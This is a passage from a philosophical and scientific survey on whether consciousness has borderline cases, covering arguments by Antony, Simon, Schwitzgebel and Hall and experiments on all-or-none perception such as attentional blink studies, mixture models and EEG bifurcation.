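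Chin presents Antony's view of what could vary in this way between a nonconscious state and a conscious one as a dilemma. Some properties imply consciousness, such as having a point of view or having *qualia* (the felt qualities of experience). A nonconscious state has neither, so these properties can't run through the whole series. Patterns of neural firing can, but Antony argues that they are not part of our ordinary concept of consciousness, which is neutral about what consciousness is. Materialists, dualists and idealists (who think reality is fundamentally mental) all use this concept to state their disagreement, which they could not do if it already implied that consciousness was a matter of neurons.

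Antony also considers how long an experience lasts and how intense it is. Both vary, but a creature having even a brief, weak experience is conscious while it lasts, so neither kind of variation produces borderline cases of consciousness.

Antony concludes that the concept of a conscious state is sharp. The concept of a conscious creature must then be sharp too, because a creature is conscious only if it can have conscious states. On this view, someone who says that a fish is borderline conscious doesn't understand what they are attributing to the fish. Antony acknowledges that the argument is not conclusive, because there may be a suitable property that nobody has thought of, or the concept may have elements that we can't introspect. But without evidence of either, Antony thinks it is rational to assume that neither exists.

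Chin objects that we can picture a series of brains without becoming materialists. A dualist may believe that every conscious human state comes with some pattern of neural firing, and can imagine that pattern gradually changing. Functional properties are even more neutral, because an immaterial soul could in principle have states that play the same roles. So it seems people with any of these views could imagine the series Antony asks for.

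However, imagining a series is not enough. A dualist may picture neural firing changing gradually across a row of brains and still have no idea which brains are borderline conscious, or whether any are. With baldness, we can anticipate the borderline cases from the amount of hair. Antony seems to need the stronger requirement that the varying property explains which cases are clear and which are borderline.

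Simon agrees with Antony's conclusion but doubts that any version of the requirement works. As Antony states the conditions, the members of the series need only have something in common, and existing would be enough. If the common property must also explain where each member falls, the philosopher Berit Brogaard argues that the requirement is so strong that even "bald" would fail it. Simon also questions whether the concept of consciousness is as free of physical content as Antony supposes. Perhaps anyone who understands the word knows that a conscious being must have some functional complexity. Functional complexity comes in degrees, so it could be the missing scale.

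The history of the concept of life also poses a problem for Antony. Antony says that a vague concept of life replaced a sharp one when people came to accept borderline cases such as viruses, and that biologists justified the change with theories so powerful that the older views could not survive. Materialists about consciousness have produced nothing comparable, so Antony thinks that, for now, our sharp concept of consciousness gives us reason to doubt their theories.

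Chin finds this an implausible account of how science changes. On that account, the first biologists to suspect that life had borderline cases would have had to regard their own theory as either false or not about life until it had been accepted. Simon adds that people may have exchanged one concept of life for another, or they may have discovered that the word "life" had always been vague. If it had always been vague, then people before modern biology couldn't conceive of borderline cases of life even though there were many.

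### Descriptions that show why a case is borderline

Simon replaces Antony's series with the simpler requirement that every borderline case has some true description that shows why it is borderline. If Al is a borderline case of "tall", "Al is five feet ten" shows why to anyone who understands the word, at least among ordinary European men. For "orange", we could point to a particular reddish shade. Simon calls this kind of description a positive characterization. "Al is a borderline case of 'tall'" is not one, because it doesn't show why he is borderline.

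To support the requirement, Simon contrasts vagueness with a more hidden kind of indeterminacy. The philosopher Saul Kripke discussed a sceptical argument that nothing settles whether by "plus" we mean addition or some odd operation that gives the same answer for every sum anyone has done so far. Even if the sceptic is right and it is unsettled what 67 plus 58 is, we wouldn't call "plus" vague. Simon suggests that this is because competent speakers can respond to vagueness, for instance by hesitating, whereas nobody could be expected to respond to the indeterminacy in "plus". When speakers hesitate over Al, something about Al makes that appropriate, and a positive characterization describes that feature.

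Simon combines this requirement with the claim that zombies, the imagined physical duplicates of people that have no experience, are conceivable. In the argument that follows, "physical" includes facts about structure and function:

1. Every borderline case of every word has a positive characterization.
2. Zombies are conceivable. However many physical facts a person knows, they can't work out by reasoning alone that anything is conscious.
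3. Knowing all the rules for using the words would not help them to work it out.
4. If a physical description were a positive characterization of a borderline case of "conscious", a person who knew the rules could work out from it that the creature was borderline, and so that not everything is determinately a zombie.
5. So no physical description is a positive characterization of a borderline case of "conscious".
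6. No description that mentions experience is one either.
7. So "conscious" has no borderline cases.

An example illustrates the first five steps. Suppose a biologist learns that a signal in a snail's nervous system reaches four of the ten systems that could use it. This description might show that the signal is a borderline case of being "widely available". But the biologist can still suppose, without contradicting herself, that the snail has no experience, and even that nothing does. If the snail determinately has no experience, it is not a borderline case of consciousness. So the description doesn't show that the snail is borderline, and a longer physical description wouldn't either.

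Step 5 rules out many proposed examples of borderline consciousness, as long as they are described in physical terms. Philosophers have imagined a brain whose neurons move further and further apart while tiny devices keep them in touch, and a message that reaches almost enough of the brain to count as globally broadcast. Others have pointed to slugs, or to patients with increasingly severe brain injuries.

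Simon's argument threatens materialists more directly than the usual zombie argument because it requires only that zombies are conceivable, not that they are possible. Many materialists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible, and this reply doesn't work against Simon's argument. Materialists can still dispute step 1, or dispute step 2 by saying that someone who really understood all the physical facts would see that zombies make no sense.

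### Falling asleep and faint tones

Step 6 concerns descriptions that mention experience, and Simon goes through those philosophers have suggested. Some only say that the case is borderline. Suppose that consciousness is a neural rhythm of roughly 40 cycles a second, and that a creature is a borderline case of having this rhythm. It may follow that the creature is borderline conscious, but only by logic from the supposed identity. A speaker wouldn't recognise anything in the description as a sign of borderline experience, in the way they would recognise a height of five feet ten as a sign of being borderline tall.

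Other examples shift the problem to another word. Suppose a creature definitely feels either pain or nothing at all, but it is vague which. It would be borderline conscious. But we would still need to describe what makes this a borderline case of *pain*, and the familiar borderline cases don't help, because a dental patient who can't tell whether a feeling is pain or pressure still definitely feels something.

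Falling asleep and the hearing test are the most tempting examples of borderline consciousness, but Simon says that both may have a determinate cut-off that nobody can find. As you fall asleep, your thoughts become disjointed, your body seems to drift away, and afterwards you can't say when your experience stopped. Your last experience might still end at an exact instant, even though you are too drowsy to notice it and can't remember it later. On each trial of the hearing test, there might likewise be an exact volume below which the tone produces no experience, even though the volunteer's judgements are too unreliable to locate it.

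An epistemicist would say that Al's height is also consistent with an unknown cut-off. But someone who knows Al's height knows everything about him that matters to whether he is tall, while the account of falling asleep leaves out the fact in question, whether any experience was present at a given moment. The account therefore explains why we are uncertain without showing that the case is borderline.

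Simon accepts that some of these cases may be borderline, since the descriptions don't rule it out. No general principle rules out every description that mentions experience, so step 6 depends on checking the known candidates one by one. Someone might think of another candidate, or the right description might need words that nobody has yet.

Simon takes one version of this last possibility seriously. According to Russellian monism, physics describes the structure and behavior of matter but not what matter is like in itself, and this intrinsic nature helps to make up experience. If the view is right, someone who understood the intrinsic nature of a snail's neurons might see at once why the snail was borderline conscious. Simon therefore concludes only that "conscious" has no borderline cases if Russellian monism is false.

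The exception may be larger than it looks. According to a review of Tye's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tye objects that Russellian monists still explain human experience by how the basic ingredients are arranged, and that being arranged in the right way is a matter of degree. Tye regards this as a fault because he wants consciousness to be sharp, but it suggests that if Russellian monism is true, borderline cases are likely, even though we can't conceive of them now.

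An ordinary materialist can't claim the same exception. Materialists usually think that physics leaves nothing out when it describes structure and function, and step 5 already covers every such description, including those in future textbooks. A materialist who accepts both that zombies are conceivable and that consciousness is vague has to reject Simon's first step.

Simon's conclusion also doesn't rule out the structural reading. Simon uses "borderline" to mean *vague*, in a sense that requires speakers to be able, in principle, to respond to the vagueness, and leaves open that "conscious" might be indeterminate in some other way. So it could be neither determinately true nor determinately false that the snail is conscious, for a reason that no competent speaker could detect, as with "plus" on the sceptic's view. In that case, Simon wouldn't call the snail a borderline case, but it would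 be one on the definition used here.

### Asking what a borderline state is like

Schwitzgebel replies that people who find borderline consciousness inconceivable are trying to imagine how a borderline state would feel. By definition, there is not determinately anything that it feels like, so if they succeeded, they would be imagining a determinate experience instead. Schwitzgebel compares this to having to prove you are incompetent by filling in a form, when filling it in proves you are competent. Similarly, if you looked at a crowd through a filter that shows only people who are determinately bald, you would see nobody who is borderline bald, but it would be a mistake to conclude that there is no such person.

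In another sense, Schwitzgebel thinks, borderline consciousness is conceivable, because the idea isn't contradictory in the way that a four-sided triangle is. Mathematicians likewise use imaginary numbers without contradiction. A pupil may object that nobody can hold 3*i* pebbles, which is true but is the wrong test.

A good theory of consciousness might make the idea of borderline consciousness more familiar. Suppose we knew that a brain's workspace is determinately conscious at size X and determinately not at size X − 1,000, and that nothing abrupt happens in between. Scientists could then study workspaces of size X − 360 and X − 742, find out which animals have them, and get used to thinking about them without imagining what it is like to have one.

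Antony anticipated this reply and answers that our inability to introspect borderline states doesn't show that the boundary is vague. Schwitzgebel agrees. The reply only removes an objection, and the argument for vagueness comes from the graded physical basis of consciousness.

The reply works well against the simple intuition and against McGinn, who asks us to imagine how the world appears to a borderline creature. It works less well against Simon, who asks for any description that would show a competent speaker why a case is borderline, not for how a borderline state would feel. Simon's request involves no contradiction, and we can give such descriptions for "tall" and "orange".

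Schwitzgebel replies to Simon that we may not be fully competent with the word "conscious". We learned it from clear cases, much as people in 1500 learned "gold" from samples. They could talk about gold although they understood it poorly, and we may likewise be talking about a vague property without properly grasping its borderline cases. Goff would object that we can't be ignorant in this way, because attending to an experience reveals its essence. Schwitzgebel doubts that introspection is so powerful and that knowing a thing's essence always includes knowing its borderline cases.

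But appealing to future competence may not answer Simon's argument. Step 3 is about people who have completely mastered the words, and Simon thinks even they could conceive of a zombie world. Schwitzgebel doesn't dispute that zombies are conceivable, so he has to reject step 1 and say that a word can have borderline cases for which no description, at least in our current vocabulary, would ever show why they are borderline.

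Schwitzgebel also considers the objection that no experience seems closer than another to being no experience at all, whereas of two bald men, the one with slightly more hair is closer to being a borderline case. One response is that many vague words are like this. Humans, worms and trees all seem equally alive, and none is closer than the others to being a borderline case of life. The other response is that some experiences are closer to being borderline, perhaps because they are less vivid or because fewer systems in the brain can use them. Schwitzgebel prefers not to rely on this second response. It would give Antony the missing scale only if a very faint experience could shade into a state that is not determinately an experience, which the two sides dispute.

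### Must borderline cases be recognisable?

Antony and Simon both assume that if a word has borderline cases, competent speakers can in some way recognise them. The philosopher Geoffrey Hall argues that this assumption has an unacceptable consequence when we combine it with another that is hard to deny. The two principles are:

- **Recognition:** if it is borderline whether something is so, someone could know that it is borderline.
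- **Preclusion:** if it is borderline whether something is so, nobody can know that it is so, and nobody can know that it is not so.

Together they imply that it is never borderline whether something is a borderline case. The proof is by contradiction and applies to any vague word. The example here uses "tall" and a man called Ben who is slightly taller than Al.

1. Suppose it is borderline whether Ben is a borderline case of "tall".
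2. By Preclusion, nobody can know that Ben is a borderline case.
3. By Recognition, if Ben were a borderline case, someone could know it. Nobody can, so Ben is not a borderline case.
4. By Recognition again, someone could know the supposition in step 1.
5. That person could reason through steps 2 and 3, and so come to know that Ben is not a borderline case.
6. But by Preclusion, nobody can know that Ben is not a borderline case, since we supposed that it is borderline whether he is. This is a contradiction, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

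In the notation used earlier, the conclusion is that BBp is never true. Besides the two principles, the proof assumes only that people can know these principles and that someone who reasons carefully from what they know gains knowledge.

The result means that "tall" has no higher-order vagueness. Among men lined up by height, there would be an exact point where the borderline cases stop and the tall men begin. Hall rejects this result, so Hall must also reject one of the principles. Preclusion is harder to reject, since nearly everyone who writes about vagueness accepts it. If Recognition is false, a word can have borderline cases that nobody could ever know to be borderline, and "conscious" may be such a word.

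Anyone who doubts that higher-order vagueness exists can accept the result and keep both principles. Simon may also be able to avoid the result. The positive characterization requirement is only that a suitable description exists, not that anybody knows it applies, and Simon allows that competent speakers can be ignorant or mistaken about which cases are borderline. But the description is supposed to put a sufficiently competent speaker in a position to see why the case is borderline. If someone in that position would know that it is borderline, Recognition follows for every case whose description somebody could know.

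A defender of sharpness might retreat to a weaker principle, that every vague word has *some* borderline cases that people can recognise. Hall's proof doesn't refute this, because step 3 needs Recognition to apply to Ben in particular. "Tall" satisfies the weaker principle, since Al is recognisably borderline, while "conscious" apparently has no recognisable borderline cases at all. (On the columnar theory of higher-order vagueness, even Al fails, because nothing is ever determinately borderline.)

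The weaker principle is harder to justify, though. Simon's requirement came from an idea about what vagueness is, so it was meant to hold without exception. Once we allow that some borderline cases are unrecognisable, the only support for the weaker principle is a generalisation from words like "tall", "red" and "bald". That generalisation gives us some reason to expect recognisable borderline cases of consciousness, but the reason is weaker if we can explain why consciousness should be an exception.

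### Agreement about the precise facts

Another argument for sharpness relies on rational supervenience, the principle that a rational person's opinions about precise matters fix their opinions about vague ones. This argument doesn't require anyone to recognise a borderline case. Suppose two people know exactly how much hair a man has and how it is arranged. If one is almost certain he is bald and the other is almost certain he is not, they seem to disagree only about the word, and at least one of them is making a mistake.

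Disagreements about consciousness look different. Two scientists could agree about every neuron in the snail, yet one could be confident that it has experiences and the other confident that it doesn't. Neither would have to be irrational. The argument concludes that whether the snail is conscious must be a further, sharp fact, rather than a vague matter that the precise facts settle as far as anything can.

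Hall answers with a parallel argument about spectrum inversion, the old idea that another person's colour experiences might be systematically swapped, so that ripe tomatoes look to her the way grass looks to you. Two people might agree about every physical fact concerning Ana's eyes and brain but disagree about whether tomatoes give her a reddish or a greenish experience, and again neither need be irrational. By the same reasoning, there could be no borderline cases of having a reddish experience. But there plainly are such cases, because as a light changes slowly from red to orange, your experience passes through shades that are neither clearly reddish nor clearly orangish. Since the parallel argument leads to a false conclusion, the original argument can't be sound as it stands.

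Both arguments treat the physical facts as if they were the only precise facts. But the two people who disagree about Ana also disagree about a precise matter, the exact shade she experiences. If they agreed on the shade, they would have no serious dispute about whether to call it reddish. Similarly, the scientists' dispute about the snail might come from a disagreement about something precise, such as which physical property experience depends on, so "conscious" could still be vague.

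The parallel shows that rational disagreement is compatible with vagueness, but the two cases still differ. For reddish experiences, we can state the precise facts because people know a range of exact shades from experience. Nobody has described a similar range from no experience to some. If we try to list the snail's exact experiences, the snail is determinately conscious as soon as the list has one entry. Hall's parallel removes one reason for thinking that Antony's missing scale can't exist, but it doesn't supply the scale.

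The principle itself is also open to doubt. Wright and Keefe think that people who can see all the same facts may reasonably differ about a borderline case. If so, two people could know every precise fact about the snail and still reasonably disagree about whether it is conscious, even if its consciousness were as vague as baldness.

### Why borderline cases would stay hidden

If there are borderline cases of consciousness, someone has to explain why nobody can point to one, when people can easily point to a borderline bald man. Hall explains this by saying that such cases would be hidden both from the creature itself and from everyone watching it.

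The patient waking from her anaesthetic could learn by introspection that she was in a borderline state only if she could notice it. But people use introspection to learn about the experiences they have, and in a borderline state there is not determinately any experience to notice. If she were clear-headed enough to think "I seem to be only half conscious", that thought would itself be an experience, and she would be determinately conscious. Memory would not help either, because whatever she recalled afterwards would seem to be either an experience or a gap.

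An observer can judge whether someone is bald by looking at their hair. The doctors can measure how widely signals spread through her brain and watch her begin to respond, but they can't judge from this whether she is conscious unless they already know which measurements go with experience. They can't work that out by reasoning from the physical facts, because of the same gap that allows people to conceive of zombies. If they can't tell in this way which brain states are conscious, they can't tell which are borderline either.

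Hall and Simon therefore use the same gap for opposite purposes. Simon argues that because no physical description could reveal a borderline case, there are none. Hall uses the gap to explain why we would fail to recognise borderline cases even if there were many.

How much our failure to find clear borderline cases supports sharpness now depends on how good the explanation is. If borderline cases would always be hidden, we would find none whether consciousness is sharp or vague, so the failure is no evidence either way. Suppose someone starts with even odds between sharpness and vagueness, and thinks that if borderline cases exist, there is a 90% chance they would stay hidden and a 10% chance we would have found one by now. Finding none should raise their credence in sharpness only from 50% to about 53%. If they put the chance of borderline cases staying hidden at 50% instead, their credence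 should rise to about 67%.

The explanation is most convincing for whole creatures. A borderline state in a creature that is otherwise wide awake should be easier to notice, because the volunteer in the hearing test can think clearly about whether there was a tone. Even so, there may be nothing definite for the volunteer to find. Schwitzgebel suggests that borderline states might be hard to introspect, rare, or confined to nonhuman animals. This is plausible, but it makes the view harder to test, because it would not count against the view if a volunteer reported nothing between hearing a tone and not hearing one.

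Defenders of borderline consciousness who accept Hall's explanation of why nobody could recognise a borderline case can no longer offer their best-known examples, the half-asleep person and the barely audible tone, as cases that anyone can recognise. Their argument then depends almost entirely on the graded physical basis of consciousness and on whatever theory connects that basis to experience. Scientists might eventually use such a theory to identify borderline brain states, as in Schwitzgebel's example of the workspace, but they would have to establish it using clear cases and then trust what it implied about the unclear ones.

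Defenders of sharpness have no direct evidence of this kind either. Nobody has identified the last instant of experience before sleep, and Simon's account of falling asleep requires that an exact cut-off could go unnoticed. Defenders of sharpness would also have to use a theory to infer where the cut-off is.

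## Experiments on whether perception is all-or-none

Psychologists can test whether perception is all-or-none by showing someone a barely visible word hundreds of times and asking each time how well they saw it. If perception is all-or-none, the person should see the word clearly on some trials and not at all on others. If it is graded, they should also see it faintly on some trials.

Consciousness could have a sharp edge even if experiments showed that perception is graded, since a faint experience is still determinately an experience. An all-or-none result looks harder to reconcile with the structural reading, because a jump from nothing to a clear image seems to leave little in between.

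### Ratings during the attentional blink

In the attentional blink, people often miss the second of two targets in a rapid stream of images if it follows the first by 200 to 600 milliseconds. Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, used this effect to present words at the threshold of perception. After each stream, participants rated how visible the second target had been on a scale with 21 positions, from "not seen" to "maximal visibility". They rarely used the middle of the scale. When a word fell within the blink, they either saw it as clearly as a word outside the blink or did not detect it at all.

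Sergent and Dehaene suggest that this all-or-none pattern comes from a bifurcation in brain activity, in which small random differences send the activity towards one of two very different states. But the gap in the middle of the scale seems to depend on the method. In attentional-blink experiments by Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn (2011), people's ratings were continuous when the identification task was harder and awareness was measured differently, by having people bet on whether their answers were right.

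Whether perception appears all-or-none may also depend on how people direct their attention. In *Two faces of perceptual awareness during the attentional blink*, participants reproduced the second of two targets on a continuous scale instead of rating its visibility. When the first target made them spread their attention over more than one location, their answers suggested a gradual loss of awareness, with an impoverished version of the second target remaining. When they attended to a single location, the loss looked all-or-none. An all-or-none result in one experiment therefore doesn't establish that perception is always all-or-none.

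Failing to report a target is also different from failing to see it. *The Experiential Blink* reports an experiment in which people both identified the second target and rated its visibility. The two measures varied differently with the delay between the targets. Some apparent failures to see the target may therefore be failures to store it in memory.

### What the steps on a scale mean

A scale with labels only at its ends leaves people to decide for themselves what the middle means. Ramsøy and Overgaard tried to avoid this by letting observers invent their own categories. They showed people very brief triangles, circles and squares in different colours and positions, and asked how clear each aspect was. According to Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2024), in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, the observers all ended up with four categories:

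1. no experience
2. a brief or weak glimpse
3. an almost clear image
4. an absolutely clear image

These became the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which many researchers now use to look for intermediate levels of awareness. A weak glimpse is already an experience, so only the boundary between the scale's first two steps, "no experience" and "a weak glimpse", matters for borderline consciousness. Someone in a borderline state would have no category for it and would presumably choose one of these two. Researchers can therefore use the scale to detect differences in how clear experiences are, but not a state between the faintest glimpse and no experience.

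The wording of the lowest step matters too. Kumar and Srinivasan (2026), in *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load*, asked "How clearly did you see the scene?" and labelled the lowest step "Not at all clearly". A person who saw a grey blur could truthfully choose that answer, but not "no experience". If researchers count every answer on the lowest step as unseen, they may count some faint experiences as none.

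People also differ in how much they need to see before they will say they saw something. Psychologists call this their criterion, and it can shift during a session. Suppose the strength of the evidence in an observer's visual system varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, with an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. An observer who moves up a step on a four-step scale when the evidence passes 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 will use the steps on about 16%, 34%, 34% and 16% of trials. Another who moves up at 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 will use them on about 46%, 4%, 4% and 46% of trials. The first observer's perception will look graded and the second's all-or-none, even though the evidence varies in the same way for both. All-or-none perception can also look graded, because someone who always sees a word either clearly or not at all might still choose a middle step when unsure what to answer.

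*Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* (Rausch, Hellmann and Zehetleitner, 2021) presents a model in which nothing is all-or-none until the observer has to respond. In the first experiment, 34 people saw a striped square for 8 to 133 milliseconds before a chequered pattern replaced it. They said whether the stripes were horizontal or vertical, then marked on a line how clearly they had seen them.

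In the model, the observer has some evidence e about the direction of the stripes. It varies randomly from trial to trial and is stronger on average when the square stays on screen longer. The visibility rating depends on a second quantity, which varies randomly around

(1 − w)e + wr(s − m)

where s is the strength of the stimulus on that trial, m is the average strength across the experiment, and r is +1 for one answer about the stripes and −1 for the other. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It reflects how far the rating depends on features that are irrelevant to the answer, such as the size of the square. The observer compares this second quantity with a series of criteria to arrive at a rating. Since the quantity can take any value, intermediate ratings need no special explanation.

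Rausch and colleagues tested seven rival models from research on confidence, and none of them included a jump between two perceptual states. A good fit would therefore show that continuous evidence can produce such ratings, but not that it explains them better than a jump does.

Rausch and colleagues also warn against treating visibility and confidence as the same thing. In earlier experiments, most observers became confident that their answer was right at a lower stimulus strength than they needed to report seeing anything. Confidence ratings may therefore place the edge of perception at a different stimulus strength than visibility ratings do.

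### Guesses and imprecise answers

Researchers can avoid ratings by asking people to reproduce what they saw. For example, they might show a participant a tilted grating (a patch of stripes) and have her turn another grating to match it. Her errors should cluster around zero if she saw the first grating, but if she missed it, she has to guess and could choose any angle.

A mixture model, which treats data as drawn from two or more distinct states, can estimate how often each happened. Tilts cover a range of 180 degrees, so the probability density of an error of x degrees is

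f(x) = g/180 + (1 − g)N(x, σ)

where g is the share of guesses and N is a bell curve centred on zero with width σ. If awareness fades gradually, weaker perception should make people less precise, which increases σ. If awareness is all-or-none, weaker perception should only make people guess more often, which increases g.

Asplund and colleagues (2014) applied this reasoning to the attentional blink. Changing the delay between the targets changed how often people seemed to guess the second one, but the precision of their other answers stayed the same. Asplund and colleagues concluded that conscious perception is discrete and that attention affects only how likely it is to occur.

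Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, found a similar pattern when they drew attention to a stimulus after it had gone. A faint grating appeared for 50 milliseconds to the left or right of the screen's centre. A circle on one side dimmed briefly to draw attention there, either shortly before the grating appeared or after it had disappeared. The 17 participants reproduced the grating's tilt more accurately when the circle dimmed on the grating's side, even 400 milliseconds after the grating appeared. In the mixture model, nearly all the improvement came from fewer guesses. Thibault and colleagues infer that drawing attention to the grating's location after it had disappeared made people conscious of gratings they would otherwise have missed.

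Both conclusions depend on the mixture model correctly separating guesses from imprecise answers. Thibault and colleagues acknowledge that a model in which precision varies from trial to trial sometimes explains the errors in memory experiments without assuming any guesses, so they compared models with and without each feature. Taylor and Bays (2020) raise a deeper problem in *Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound on Estimates*, where they describe how a signal that weakens continuously can produce what looks like a mixture of seeing and guessing.

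Their explanation starts from neurons that each fire most strongly for one preferred tilt and less for tilts further away. A neuron's tuning width is how far the tilt can be from the preferred one before the firing drops off substantially. The brain estimates the tilt from the spikes (electrical impulses) of many such neurons. A strong signal produces many spikes, and their errors largely cancel out. A weak signal may produce only one spike, and the best estimate is then the preferred tilt of the neuron that fired, with a typical error about as large as the tuning width. With no spikes, the observer must guess. Weakening the signal therefore increases the errors only until they are about as large as the tuning width, and after that it mainly adds guesses.

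The table gives approximate results for a simplified version with a tuning width of 20 degrees. In this version, the estimate is the average preferred tilt of the neurons that fired, counting each neuron once per spike.

| Average number of spikes | Trials with no spikes | Spread of errors on other trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Less than 0.1% | 7° |
| 5 | 0.7% | 10° |
| 1 | 37% | 18° |
| 0.5 | 61% | 19° |

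When the average number of spikes falls from 1 to 0.5, guesses rise from 37% to 61% of trials, but the other answers become only about one degree less precise. With noisy data, a researcher could easily conclude that precision had not changed and that perception was all-or-none. But the signal weakened smoothly, and the calculation includes no threshold for awareness.

Taylor and Bays obtained very similar results from a more realistic simulation, which used recordings of 408 neurons in two macaques. Those neurons differ from one another and have some background activity, so there is no clean division between trials with spikes and trials without. This matters because a defender of all-or-none perception could otherwise count trials with no spikes as misses. Taylor and Bays also found that, in published experiments where people remembered tilts, the fitted width levelled off at about 20 degrees,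 which is consistent with measurements of real neurons.

Their analysis concerns memory, and the attentional blink may work differently, but it suggests checking how precise people's answers are outside the blink. In the first two rows of the table, halving the signal makes answers noticeably less precise and adds almost no guesses. So if people are very precise outside the blink, a gradual loss of signal should reduce their precision first. More guesses with no loss of precision would then be good evidence for an all-or-none process. The same result would be much weaker evidence if their answers outside the blink were already close to the maximum spread.

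### Ignition and the spread of brain responses

Global workspace theory gives a reason to expect all-or-none perception. The brain areas that share information also excite one another, so activity in them tends either to build up and spread or to die away. Supporters of the theory call the sudden build-up ignition and think it is what happens when someone becomes conscious of a stimulus.

Earlier studies had found that average brain responses rise steeply around the threshold at which people begin to notice a stimulus. In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) point out that this does not show that perception is all-or-none, because a response that grows smoothly but unevenly with the strength of the stimulus can produce the same curve. They therefore looked at the variation between trials, which should be greatest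 near the threshold if some trials produce a high response and others a low one. This is the same mixture effect as in the earlier example of patients recovering from an anaesthetic.

Twenty people listened for two French vowels in continuous noise while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The vowels came at five volumes relative to the noise, with 160 trials at each. After each trial, participants said which vowel they had heard and rated how audible it was. In every participant, the ratings varied most near the threshold. They clustered around zero and above the midpoint of the scale, with few in between.

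For about the first quarter of a second after the vowel, brain responses grew with volume but formed a single cluster at each volume. Between about 250 and 700 milliseconds, the responses to a vowel near the threshold formed two clusters, one high and one low. When people said they had not heard the vowel, this late activity stayed at about the same low level regardless of volume. If it simply grew with volume, it should have been higher for louder vowels even when people missed them.

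Sergent and colleagues then compared statistical models directly. For most of the period from 250 to 700 milliseconds, the data favoured the bifurcation model with a probability above 95%. Before and after that period, a model with a single cluster did better. The bifurcation model also predicted whether someone would report hearing a vowel, although the researchers had fitted it without the reports. Given one heard trial and one missed trial, it would pick out the heard one more than three-quarters of the time.

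The instructions may have contributed to the gap in the ratings. Participants were told to answer zero if they heard nothing, use the left half of the scale if they doubted there was a vowel, and use the right half if they were certain. The gap therefore suggests that people rarely felt doubtful, which is not quite the same as rarely hearing something faint. But the instructions can't explain why the EEG responses formed two clusters, since those clusters don't depend on how people used the scale.

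Another worry is that the clusters come from deciding what to report, because "heard" or "not heard" is itself a yes-or-no choice. So the same 20 people also took part in a session where none of their tasks involved the vowels. They did mental arithmetic, answered quiz questions and responded to a green circle on the screen. Occasionally, they also answered a question about what was on their mind, with "the sound" as one of the options.

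The P300, a brain wave that global workspace theorists had treated as a sign of conscious access, disappeared in the session without reports. Other late activity remained, and its variation still peaked near the threshold, though at slightly higher volumes. This activity also predicted whether people would say the sound was on their mind, which they did 19% of the times they were asked. Seven other people who took part only in this session showed the same pattern, and so did five who heard pure tones instead of vowels.

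These results make it unlikely that the two clusters come only from making a decision. They also led Sergent and colleagues to revise global workspace theory by suggesting that, without a task, information reaches a smaller network, which they call a "global playground". The extent of that network is uncertain because EEG locates activity poorly. The signals that seemed to come from the frontal lobes may have spread from the temporal lobes.

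### How two states can arise

In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025) simulated 40 areas of the macaque cortex, using measured connections between them. On each trial they injected a small current into the primary visual cortex for 50 milliseconds. Activity there rose roughly in proportion to the current and quickly faded. In the prefrontal cortex, activity either reached a high level after about 200 milliseconds and stayed there, or fell back. The high level did not depend on the strength of the current, and because of random noise, the same current could lead to either outcome.

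A simpler version with only one brain area helps to explain this. It has two stable levels of excitation, close to 0 and close to 0.5, and an unstable level at about 0.2. While the stimulus is present, the low stable level disappears and excitation climbs, faster on some trials than on others because of noise. When the stimulus ends, the low level returns. If excitation has passed 0.2 by then, it continues towards 0.5; otherwise it sinks back towards 0.

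Neurons excite one another through fast receptors called AMPA and slower ones called NMDA. The full model behaved realistically only if AMPA receptors carried signals forward from the visual areas while NMDA receptors, acting on signals sent back, sustained the later activity. This led to the prediction that sensory areas should have a higher ratio of NMDA to AMPA receptors than areas higher up, and measurements of brain tissue supported it.

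This is evidence that the model describes real circuits, but it isn't evidence that ignition is experience. Klatzmann and colleagues counted a stimulus as detected whenever one prefrontal area showed strong late activity, so the simulation can't test whether an animal without that activity would see anything.

The model also shows why two clusters of trials do not imply a sharp boundary. On a successful trial, excitation passes through every level between 0 and 0.5, and it may linger near 0.2, where the forces pushing it up and down almost balance. If the high level goes with seeing the stimulus and the low level with not seeing it, what happens at 0.3 is still an open question. Researchers comparing trials half a second after the stimulus would find almost none at that level, because excitation has moved on by then. A supporter of the structural reading can therefore accept all the evidence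 for ignition and say that borderline experiences last a few dozen milliseconds.

### Follow-ups in vision

In a 2024 experiment from a laboratory at Reed College, Cohen and colleagues looked for similar dynamics in vision. They varied the time between a face and the image that masked it, so that people never saw the face, saw it about half the time, or almost always saw it. They trained a computer to tell from the EEG at one moment whether a face had appeared, then tested it on other moments. Success on those moments suggests that the pattern of brain activity has stabilised. They found such stability only when participants had to report what they saw, which counts against the idea that stable activity is a general sign of conscious perception.

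*Decoding EEG Bifurcation Dynamics Around Visual Detection Threshold in No-Report* (Nicolacoudis, 2025), an undergraduate thesis from the same laboratory, describes a simpler version of the experiment. This version had no masks and used gratings at five levels of contrast, two below the threshold, one at it and two above. At the highest contrast, stable activity did appear, from 200 to 400 milliseconds and again from 400 to 600. The computer's accuracy rose unevenly with contrast, much as people's reports of seeing the gratings did. Nicolacoudis concludes that awareness requires both an early and a late stage of stable activity.

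This fits a bifurcation but does not establish one. As Sergent and colleagues argued, an uneven rise in an average can occur without two separate states, so the spread across trials would be a better test. The thesis also compared "seen" with "unseen" gratings by comparing high contrasts with low ones, so some of the difference in brain activity may have come from the contrast rather than from awareness.

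Experiments without reports have a more general weakness, which the philosopher Ned Block calls the "bored monkey" problem. People who don't have to report a stimulus may still notice it, wonder about it and remember it, so late brain activity might reflect these thoughts and not the experience itself. Giving people another task, as Sergent and colleagues did, reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Researchers also risk removing too much, because some of the processes they try to exclude, such as attention, may be part of consciousness.

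### Seeing some features and missing others

Supporters of global workspace theory need to explain why people often choose the middle of a visibility scale. Kouider and colleagues proposed the partial awareness hypothesis, which says that people can be conscious of some features of a stimulus without being conscious of others. For example, you might see the colour of a word but not its letters, or see some of the letters without grasping the meaning. On this view, the experience of the whole word can be more or less complete even though awareness of each feature is all-or-none.

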